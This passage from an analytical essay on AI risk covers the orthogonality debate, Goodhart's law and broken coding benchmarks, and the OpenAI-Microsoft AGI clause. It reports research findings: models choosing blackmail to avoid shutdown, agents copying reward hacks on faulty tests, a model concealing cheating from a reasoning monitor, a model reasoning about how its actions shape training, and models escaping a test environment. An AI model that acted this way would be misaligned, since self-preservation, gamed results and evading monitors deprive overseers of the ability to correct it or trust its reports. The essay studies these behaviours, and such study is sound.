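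The argument could instead use "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon point out that superhuman instrumental systems already exist and threaten nobody. One is the Go program AlphaGo, which has no information about the world beyond its board. In a well-known story by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a chess computer does become dangerous, because it works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. To work this out, it has to consider more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the "frame", the limited set of things a problem-solver treats as relevant, and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. An adult does the same when letting a small child win at chess.

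Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list the thoughts that the standard argument would allow it. It could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it would win more often if it killed everyone. But it apparently could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts them and is therefore best avoided. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine could discover what is relevant to its goal but not that the goal itself needs examining.

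Müller and Cannon also consider two extra assumptions that might support the argument. The first is relativism. If no goal is better than any other, reflection has nothing to discover. But people who warn of extinction would then have to admit that it is bad only by their own standards, and Müller and Cannon complain that these people neither state nor defend the assumption. The second is that a machine might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, while Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would be better motivated to act morally. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine might have insight without motivation, but say that this assumption would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

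They have found no sound version of the argument, but they allow that one may exist and that the risk is worth investigating. They also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that a general superintelligence would cause this damage.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. His paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that both premises require only instrumental intelligence.

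He begins with four things a defender of orthogonality might say. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. He also rejects the idea that it might revise a goal but not act on the revision, because in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goal, but says it would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing good means is a large part of being intelligent.

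Häggström's main claim is that such a machine would hardly ever revise its final goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a billion by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. Häggström calls this "goal integrity". Protecting its final goal helps a machine achieve almost any such goal, as do staying switched on and acquiring resources.

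There are exceptions, such as one Häggström imagines in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to take up ecosystem preservation. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine rewrites its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

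The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not recognise some deeper measure of value than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its goal, but something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". This reply comes close to making the claim true by definition, and Häggström admits later in the paper that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

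He answers the complaint about forbidden thoughts by separating two meanings of "accessible": an agent may be able to consider a thought, or able to accept it as true. The improved AlphaGo can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, since people can, but it might not conclude that it is. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad" is also false, other things being equal, and a very intelligent machine would see that.

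That definition of "bad" is convenient for the argument, but a machine that had read human writing would know that people mean something else by the word. Häggström's better answer is that the machine could accept that killing everyone would cause enormous suffering, in the sense people intend, and still ask why it should care when its only goal is to win at Go.

He compares this single-mindedness to that of a heroin addict who robs his own mother, and suggests that people change their goals so easily because they are unsure what they want. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because many addicts wish they did not want heroin. They are better examples of people who condemn a goal but still pursue it, a case he had excluded by definition.

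Häggström thinks an intelligent machine would be bound to reform only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. For someone who gives the Tall Order a 20% chance of being true, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it is false and zero if it is true, the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

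Even zero may be too low in the favourable case, because the true morality might be bad for people. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might turn all available matter into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Bostrom has discussed this possibility and suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the universe is used to maximise pleasure.

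Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. A machine that revises its goals may settle on one that further reflection doesn't change. Orthogonality implies that almost any goal could be stable in this way, and the Tall Order implies that only one is. If there were a few stable goals, as in the middle position, developers would need to find out which ones are good for people and give the machine a starting goal close enough to one of those.

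### Whether instrumental intelligence is enough

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports Häggström. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways of carrying out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. They intend the general to illustrate the wider kind of intelligence, but she never asks whether the war is worth winning. She moves between frames with great skill while still serving a fixed final goal.

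There is therefore a reason for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. A planner can judge a new means by asking whether it serves the goal, but it can judge the final goal this way only by asking whether keeping that goal serves the goal itself. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, performs well across every environment that a computer could simulate, yet it has no way to revise what counts as reward. Nobody can build AIXI, but its definition contains no contradiction, so an agent could, at least in principle, combine great breadth with a fixed goal.

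In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into another company's systems. That also takes a wide view of what is possible, but it doesn't require judging whether the goal is worth pursuing. A machine would probably need to understand people well to escape their control for long, and Müller and Cannon suspect that this would have to include understanding ethics. But someone can understand what people value and use it to exploit them, as a successful fraudster does by knowing what will make a victim feel guilty.

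One can therefore restate the argument without the word "intelligence", keeping a single meaning throughout. A machine that could plan and act well enough across many domains might defeat people's attempts to stop it. A machine with this ability would not necessarily have aims that people would accept, and developers cannot yet reliably give it such aims. So building it is risky. This version uses "might" where Müller and Cannon's uses "would", but "might" is enough for a risk. The argument does not prove that catastrophe will follow, since someone can still doubt, as Mukunda does, that planning ability brings enough power.

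Häggström's case has a different weakness, because goal integrity works best for a machine that consults one explicit goal before each decision. Developers do not write such a goal into a large language model, and training may leave it with conflicting inclinations, like a person's. Reflection could lead such a machine to abandon an aim, because one inclination can give it a reason to act against another. But it might abandon a good aim just as easily as a bad one, so this possibility offers Müller and Cannon only limited reassurance.

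### Mitchell and Russell

Russell and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had argued over much the same point in public. In a 2021 episode of the Munk Debates podcast, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, Russell defended the motion in the title and Mitchell opposed it. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, Russell warned of machines with fixed objectives and again used the story of King Midas. Mitchell said that superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term existential risk, and she worried more about surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems.

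Much of the debate was about what counts as intelligent. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe to do someone a simple favour would lack common sense that even people have, so nobody should call it superintelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that it is very hard to write down in advance everything people mean by "good".

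Russell had made the point about understanding more directly in 2019, in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell argued that the machine might understand perfectly well. If the people who set its goal left out something they value, it could know that its plan would destroy that thing and still have no reason to change the plan.

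On one reading, Mitchell is claiming that a machine without common sense and decent values does not deserve to be called intelligent. That is a reasonable use of the word, since "intelligent" is partly praise, but the machine in Russell's examples would be just as dangerous if everyone agreed to call it "powerful" instead. Here the lack of a definition harmed the debate more than it would harm the public, because two people who disagreed about a word could seem to disagree about whether a machine would be safe.

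The more interesting reading is a prediction about how machines develop. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discusses Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels by getting rid of people. She argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self are hard to separate from its reasoning. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would likewise develop its goals along with its other qualities by living among people, rather than having them inserted. Common sense, values and social judgement would then restrain it. Mitchell writes that she can't prove this.

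Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI* reports that she expects machines to be "socialized", because people will build them to be useful to people, and to pick up ethics as a by-product. She accepts that a system might find dangerously creative ways to achieve its goals, and that this could be a serious risk.

Russell can grant that intelligence has many parts. He observes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. But he has to deny that the parts of intelligence that bring power always bring good values too.

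### Whether good goals arrive unaided

Large language models are a partial test of Mitchell's prediction, which seems to have been right about understanding. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have written about right and wrong, and they are good at working out what someone means by a loosely worded request. A current chatbot would be unlikely to interpret a request to reduce carbon dioxide as a request to kill everyone.

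Understanding a consideration is different from being moved by it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives a typical example of the reasoning of models that chose blackmail. The model writes that its plan is an "ethical gray area" and that others could consider it blackmail. It then goes ahead, because being shut down would end its ability to serve its goal.

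So the model raised the moral objection unprompted, but the objection did not change what it did. This is a problem for Müller and Cannon, who doubt that a machine could think of robbing a bank for the sake of its goal without also thinking of reasons not to. It seems a machine can think of both and still rob the bank. Greater ability did not help either in the one comparison that Kutasov and colleagues mention, where Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

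Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the models' safety training, which at the time consisted largely of ordinary conversations. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from human writing, where many stories about AI have a villain. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, being "socialized" taught the models to play bad characters as well as good ones.

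Kutasov and colleagues then tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4 with extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which encouraged it to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
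| Nearly three times as many examples with such reasoning | About 1% |
| A far smaller set in which the AI advises people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice worked although it looked nothing like the tests. In the advice, the person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked it through. The model trained on the advice also did better on broader checks than models trained on imitations of the test. In a separate experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

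Müller and Cannon could take some encouragement from this, since examples with reasons worked much better than examples without. But people produced the improvement by choosing the principles, writing training material around them and rewriting the answers to fit. When the researchers left out the last round of rewriting, the rate in the advice experiment rose back to 19%. The results therefore show that developers can teach better behaviour, but they don't show that capable models acquire it unaided. It also remains unclear whether the model finds the reasons convincing or has only learned to behave as if it does. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved.

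Even deliberate training did not always carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very unlike that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. If good behaviour can fail to spread even when developers want it to, one should not count on it spreading by itself. This finding concerns current training methods for one family of models, however, and leaves open whether a much more capable model would make its own values consistent, and whether they would then be good.

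Häggström's goal integrity also has a possible early counterpart in the language model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training data and so influence later models. It sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading records of routine tests at Apollo Research, a safety lab. Nobody had asked the model to reason this way, and the tests did not mention training.

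GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals, since a model could behave well during training to avoid correction and then pursue its own aims. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model trying to work out what would earn reward. The finding makes it harder to dismiss goal integrity as purely theoretical, but it does not establish Häggström's claim. The model reasoned like this only occasionally, and a model that thinks about what kind of agent to be does not obviously have a fixed final goal. It might be doing some of the reflecting that Müller and Cannon had in mind.

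### What would settle it

These findings bear differently on two claims that are easily confused. The first is that general intelligence and a bad final goal can't coexist. A single machine would refute this if it had abilities at least as broad as a person's, understood the moral objections to its goal, had time to think them over, and still pursued the goal in many different situations. The blackmailing models don't meet this standard, because a short fictional scenario gave them the goals they acted on, and their behaviour changed with details such as a name. No number of well-behaved machines could prove the claim, since the next one might be different.

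The other claim is that more capable machines tend to acquire better goals. Researchers could test this by giving the same odd or mildly harmful goal to a series of increasingly capable models, in a closed environment and without safety training. They could then let each model examine its goal at length and see whether the more capable ones dropped it more often. They would also want to start some models with quite different goals. If these models arrived at similar aims, that would support the idea that goals settle into a few stable sets, whereas models keeping their original goals would support orthogonality.

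Even then, every large language model is trained on a great deal of human moral argument, so a clear drift towards kindness might come from the training data and not from intelligence. A model that reasons about its own training, as GLM-5.3 sometimes does, might also infer the purpose of the experiment and only act as if its goals had changed. Researchers would need a way to check its goals that did not depend on its statements or on its behaviour when it thought it was being watched.

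## Whether a vague aim turns into harmful proxies

Developers train a language model to earn rewards and then judge it by its test scores, so it can learn bad habits from badly chosen rewards and tests whether or not it reflects on its goals. According to the argument for danger, developers make these bad choices because they lack a definition of intelligence.

The proposed mechanism has four steps. A company sets a vague aim, such as general intelligence. Because it cannot measure that aim, it adopts a proxy, such as a benchmark score or the reward a model earns in training. It then selects strongly for the proxy, by training for longer or by comparing many versions of a model and keeping the best. Finally, the score diverges from the aim.

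People also set proxies for one another when their aims are vague. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the example of a university that wants good scientists. A good scientist is very hard to define exactly, so the university looks at the impact of their work. Impact is also hard to measure, so it counts citations. An ambitious scientist then has a reason to write what others will cite, which may not be the most careful work.

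### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Later writers extended the idea to schools, hospitals and computers. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the name now covers several different problems, and they distinguish four. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the other examples are Manheim and Garrabrant's.

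| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores owe something to error as well as to merit | A team that picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are worse than their height suggests |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for |
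| Causal | Someone's action changes the score without changing what it stood for | A teacher alters pupils' marks |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | In a story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Manheim and Garrabrant think the regressional variant is unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* explains that it is also the easiest to allow for, since an evaluator who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount high scores. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the measure may work well until it fails.

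### How much selection is too much

Suppose a company tests many AI systems. Their true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and so does the error in the test. Both follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other. A system's score is its quality plus the error, so quality accounts for half of the variance in scores. The expected quality of a system that scores 4 is therefore

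*4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2*

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a more general formula for normally distributed quality and error, which also produces a factor of one half when the two variances are equal.

The system is only half as good as its score suggests, but its quality of 2 is still higher than that of about 98% of the systems. The company could correct for this by halving every score, but the ranking would stay the same, so it would choose the same system. The test is less useful for comparing the best candidates. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all the systems but only about 0.27 among those that score above 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this kind of case "benign" because the quality of the selected systems keeps rising as the company selects more strictly.

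Rare but large errors can remove the entire gain. Suppose a second test is perfectly accurate for 999 of every 1,000 systems, but the remaining one happens to trigger a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. This test looks much better than the first, with a correlation of 0.95 between score and quality. The table compares the average quality of the systems the company keeps under each test.

| Company keeps systems scoring above | Average quality, common small errors | Average quality, rare large errors | Share of kept systems that benefit from the flaw in the second test |
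|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 | 43% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 | 97% |

With a cut-off of 4, the second test is almost useless. Hardly any system is good enough to score that high without the flaw, so nearly all the systems that pass have benefited from it and are no better than average. A company that had only tried cut-offs of 1 and 2 would have had good reason to trust the test.

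In this example, the flaw always adds the same number of points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied errors without such a limit. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, harder selection can become useless or harmful. They suggest that with such errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 may be unsafe for choosing fewer than the top 49% of candidates, and that choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is very cautious. Under it, the company in the example would keep about a third of its systems, although average quality keeps rising until only about 1% remain.

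Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar result for language models that learn from human ratings. Developers usually penalise such a model for differing too much from the version they started with. Loosening this penalty still makes the model more useful if very large errors in the reward are extremely rare, but if they are more common, the model can earn enormous rewards and be no more useful than before.

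Whether strong selection does harm therefore depends on what kind of errors a measure makes, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say researchers still need to find out how common the dangerous kind is. A bug that gives full marks for a wrong answer seems to be an error of this kind. Few systems will find the bug by accident, but more will as developers search harder for high scores. Errors that depend on quality can do even more damage, and so can an objective that leaves out something people need, like the clean air in the earlier example.

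### Worn-out benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified shows how a measure can lose its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and three software developers checked each one. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and automated tests check its fix. AI companies regularly reported scores on the benchmark when they released a model.

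OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026, after its audit of 138 problems found that most were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that its model o3 had often failed these problems, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the flawed problems found in the audit make up 16% of the benchmark. One problem required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose a different name would fail.

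The other problem was that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning showed that it had memorized a required setting from the software's release notes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the benchmark consists of public code, which AI companies use to train their models. But memorizing a fix raises a model's score without making it a better programmer, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

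OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct fixes, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% score must have come from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

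These audits found that the scores were unreliable but did not measure how far they were from what people wanted. In March, METR (2026) measured that gap for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, without knowing their source, and decided whether they would accept each one. They also reviewed human fixes that the projects had adopted and accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the results for this strictness. The models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark score. The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, but others did not solve the problem or broke something else.

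If the mechanism is right, the gap should also widen as companies select harder, but the evidence for this is weak. METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the acceptance rate. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to about 4 points, with a far larger margin of error. METR also notes that the models had one attempt at each fix, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again.

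A misleading benchmark can do harm because companies act on its results. OpenAI uses benchmark results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and it warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases and distort research priorities. A test that rejects correct answers may be worse for safety than one that accepts wrong ones, because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

### Right once and right every time

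A benchmark can also measure something real that differs from what users need. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question.

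Chance accounts for much of this difference. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The single-try score correctly measured success on one attempt, which is useful to someone who can check each answer and ask again, but it would mislead someone who wants to leave the model running unattended. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

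Kelly and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on the hardest tasks models can do and neglected how reliably they do easy ones. However, their own test is not a fair sample of easy questions, because they kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text.

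Rewording a question can also change the result. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it originally got right, but correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of those it originally got wrong. If models had mainly memorised the original questions, rewording should have hurt much more often than it helped. Yet across six benchmarks, models did not consistently score higher on the original wording. These results suggest that the scores are noisy, but not that selection has inflated them.

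### How cheating spreads among agents

Models can also exploit a bad measure while doing a task. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how it spreads among AI agents that work in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model as one agent. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid recorded their design and predictions before running them.

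Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete properly. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
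|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The 94% comes from live teams, where the agents who saw a cheat may have had problems that were especially likely to lead to cheating. Vaid therefore also planted the same cheat in other teams' records and varied only the information around it. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 81 of 84 agents cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

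Approval, as well as example, seems to influence whether agents cheat. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty team record and were not told this. The agents may have taken the statement as permission, although their instructions still prohibited cheating. Vaid notes that a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected.

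Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. A warning from an honest agent helped most if it came before the system accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that had not been marked as accepted, but 82% cheated when the same warning was about an accepted one.

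The cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. In one experiment, agents started a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. But the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

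Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread quickly among some current models, but they don't show how often it starts in ordinary use.

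Training a model against a cheating detector can give it a new target. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and detect cheating. The monitor worked until they made its verdict part of the training reward. Under strong training, the model then kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

### Whether the vagueness is to blame

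Vaid's agents had a clear aim, which was to write a specified program without taking certain forbidden shortcuts. The test was faulty, and agreeing on a definition of intelligence would not have fixed it. The aim behind SWE-bench Verified is also fairly clear, which is to produce a fix that a project would accept, although maintainers sometimes disagree about whether a particular fix meets it.

Proxies can fail even when the aim is exact. The developer of a spam filter might want it to make as few mistakes as possible on future emails. That aim can be written as a formula, but nobody has the future emails, so the developer trains the filter on old ones. If it fits the old emails too closely, it will do worse on new ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard this problem, known as overfitting, as an instance of Goodhart's law.

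*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) provides a case closer to intelligence. It describes a test that grades its questions by a formal measure of complexity, with a language model as the reference machine. With one such model, 3 of the 51 questions were still faulty. One asked for the continuation of a series made from the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The five terms shown were all below ten, so nothing indicated that later terms should keep only their last digits. The formal measure did not prevent these faults, though they did not change the ranking of the models.

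The weakest step in the argument is therefore the one from the vague aim to the proxy. Developers use proxies mainly because what they want is expensive, slow or impossible to observe directly, and that would still be true if everyone accepted Legg and Hutter's definition.

A vague aim could still make it harder to notice when a benchmark differs from the aim. METR could measure that gap for coding because maintainers could judge whether a fix was good enough. Nobody can do the same for intelligence without first choosing a definition, so if the aim stays vague, there may be nothing to check the benchmark against.

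A vague aim also leaves people free to choose a convenient test. Majumdar's point about the mix of tasks also applies to the mix of easy and hard questions, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains. If two models do equally well on easy questions but one is much better at hard ones, a test of mostly easy questions will hide most of the difference. A laboratory that wants help with difficult research has a reason to choose the harder test, but a company that only wants "intelligence" has no such basis for choosing. The weaker model's developer would prefer the easier test.

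Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 graduate-level questions, had a different source of bias. Its creators rejected any question that leading AI models could already answer, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). This made the exam hard, but it also made the choice of questions depend partly on what the models of the time happened to get wrong. Low scores at its launch were partly a result of this selection.

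Vague aims are usually broad too, so researchers would have to separate vagueness from breadth to find out whether vagueness itself adds harm. They could give three groups of teams the same starting model, computing power and benchmark. The first group would aim at "general intelligence", the second at an explicit list of a hundred jobs, and the third at one job from that list. Judges who did not know which team had built which system would then test every system at that one job and measure how far it fell short of the performance expected from its benchmark score. A bigger shortfall for the "general intelligence" group than for the list group would be evidence that vagueness adds harm. If those two groups did equally badly and the single-job group did well, breadth would be the cause.

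None of the studies above makes this comparison, so the claim that a vague aim makes proxies worse is plausible but unproven. Even a clear result would fall far short of showing that a catastrophe would follow. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that several well-known papers on Goodhart's law do not address which models we could use to determine whether the effect might lead to extinction.

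### Whether many changing benchmarks help

Companies can reply that they use dozens of benchmarks and replace those that stop being useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining several measures as a possible remedy. In the earlier example with common small errors, a system that scored 4 on one test had an expected quality of 2. If it averaged 4 on four tests with independent errors, the variance of the average error would be a quarter as large, and its expected quality would be 4 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 3.2. Rare flaws would also matter less, because a flaw that adds 10 points to one of ten tests adds only 1 point to the average.

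Averaging works less well when tests share an error, such as a tendency to reward confident answers. If half of the variance of each test's error came from a common source, a system that averaged 4 on four tests would have an expected quality of about 2.5, and adding more tests could not raise this above 2.7. Krakauer found that models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. This may reflect a common ability, but it could also partly reflect a common flaw, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

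New tests can distinguish between models that older tests no longer separate. On MaScQA, an older test of materials science, two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 94.8% and 94.9%. On a harder test, *FrontierMat* (2026), their scores were 18.7 percentage points apart. Humanity's First Exam came with a three-week public contest. The contest will pay $50,000 in prizes to people who find further tasks that models get wrong, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

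A new benchmark is not necessarily better, as SWE-Bench Pro showed. Some tests also stop being useful very quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 did in one of its set-ups. Frequently replacing benchmarks makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, and if the aim is vague, it is hard to tell whether the new test measures the same thing as the old one.

Changing the tests also does little to change the rewards used in training, where selection is often strongest. A new benchmark may show that a model cheats, but by then the model has already learned to do so. Vaid proposes that a system should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would at least keep work with visible flaws from becoming an approved example. To write those tests, people would still need to know what they wanted the work to do.

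## Whether something undefined can be limited

For several years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI built AGI. The two companies therefore had to agree on how to tell when this had happened and who would decide.

### The AGI clause

The $100 billion profit test, which the press reported in late 2024, depended on much more than a system's abilities. Suppose a model brings in $30 billion a year and costs $25 billion a year to run. It would take 20 years to earn $100 billion in profit. If cheaper chips and electricity cut the running cost to $10 billion a year, the same model would take five years without becoming any more intelligent. The reported test also concerned the profit a system *could* make, so the companies might have had to rely on a forecast.

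*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business innovation, follows the clause through three stages. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI reportedly made the first decision about whether it had built AGI, although it had a financial interest in the answer. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue until AGI and a panel of independent experts would check any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to any technological milestone.

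The panel reduced OpenAI's conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a definition. A panel that used Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of abilities would have rejected a declaration in 2025, while one that shared Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view of language models would have accepted one several years earlier.

The April amendment removed most of the clause's practical importance. The companies did not publicly explain why they made it or say whether the panel still has a function, so the amendment does not prove that they found the term unworkable. They had redesigned the arrangement twice in seven years, which they could do because nobody else was a party to it. If a legislature had copied the trigger into a statute, the companies could not have renegotiated it, and a court might have had to decide what AGI meant.

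### Who decides what counts

Aguilera Briones wants people to judge a definition of AGI both by its content and by who controls it. The first part of the framework rates the content as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether independent testers could apply the definition, whether it requires breadth, whether it is clear about autonomy, whether it gives a precise standard of comparison, and whether results stay comparable over time.

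| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear on autonomy | Precise standard | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
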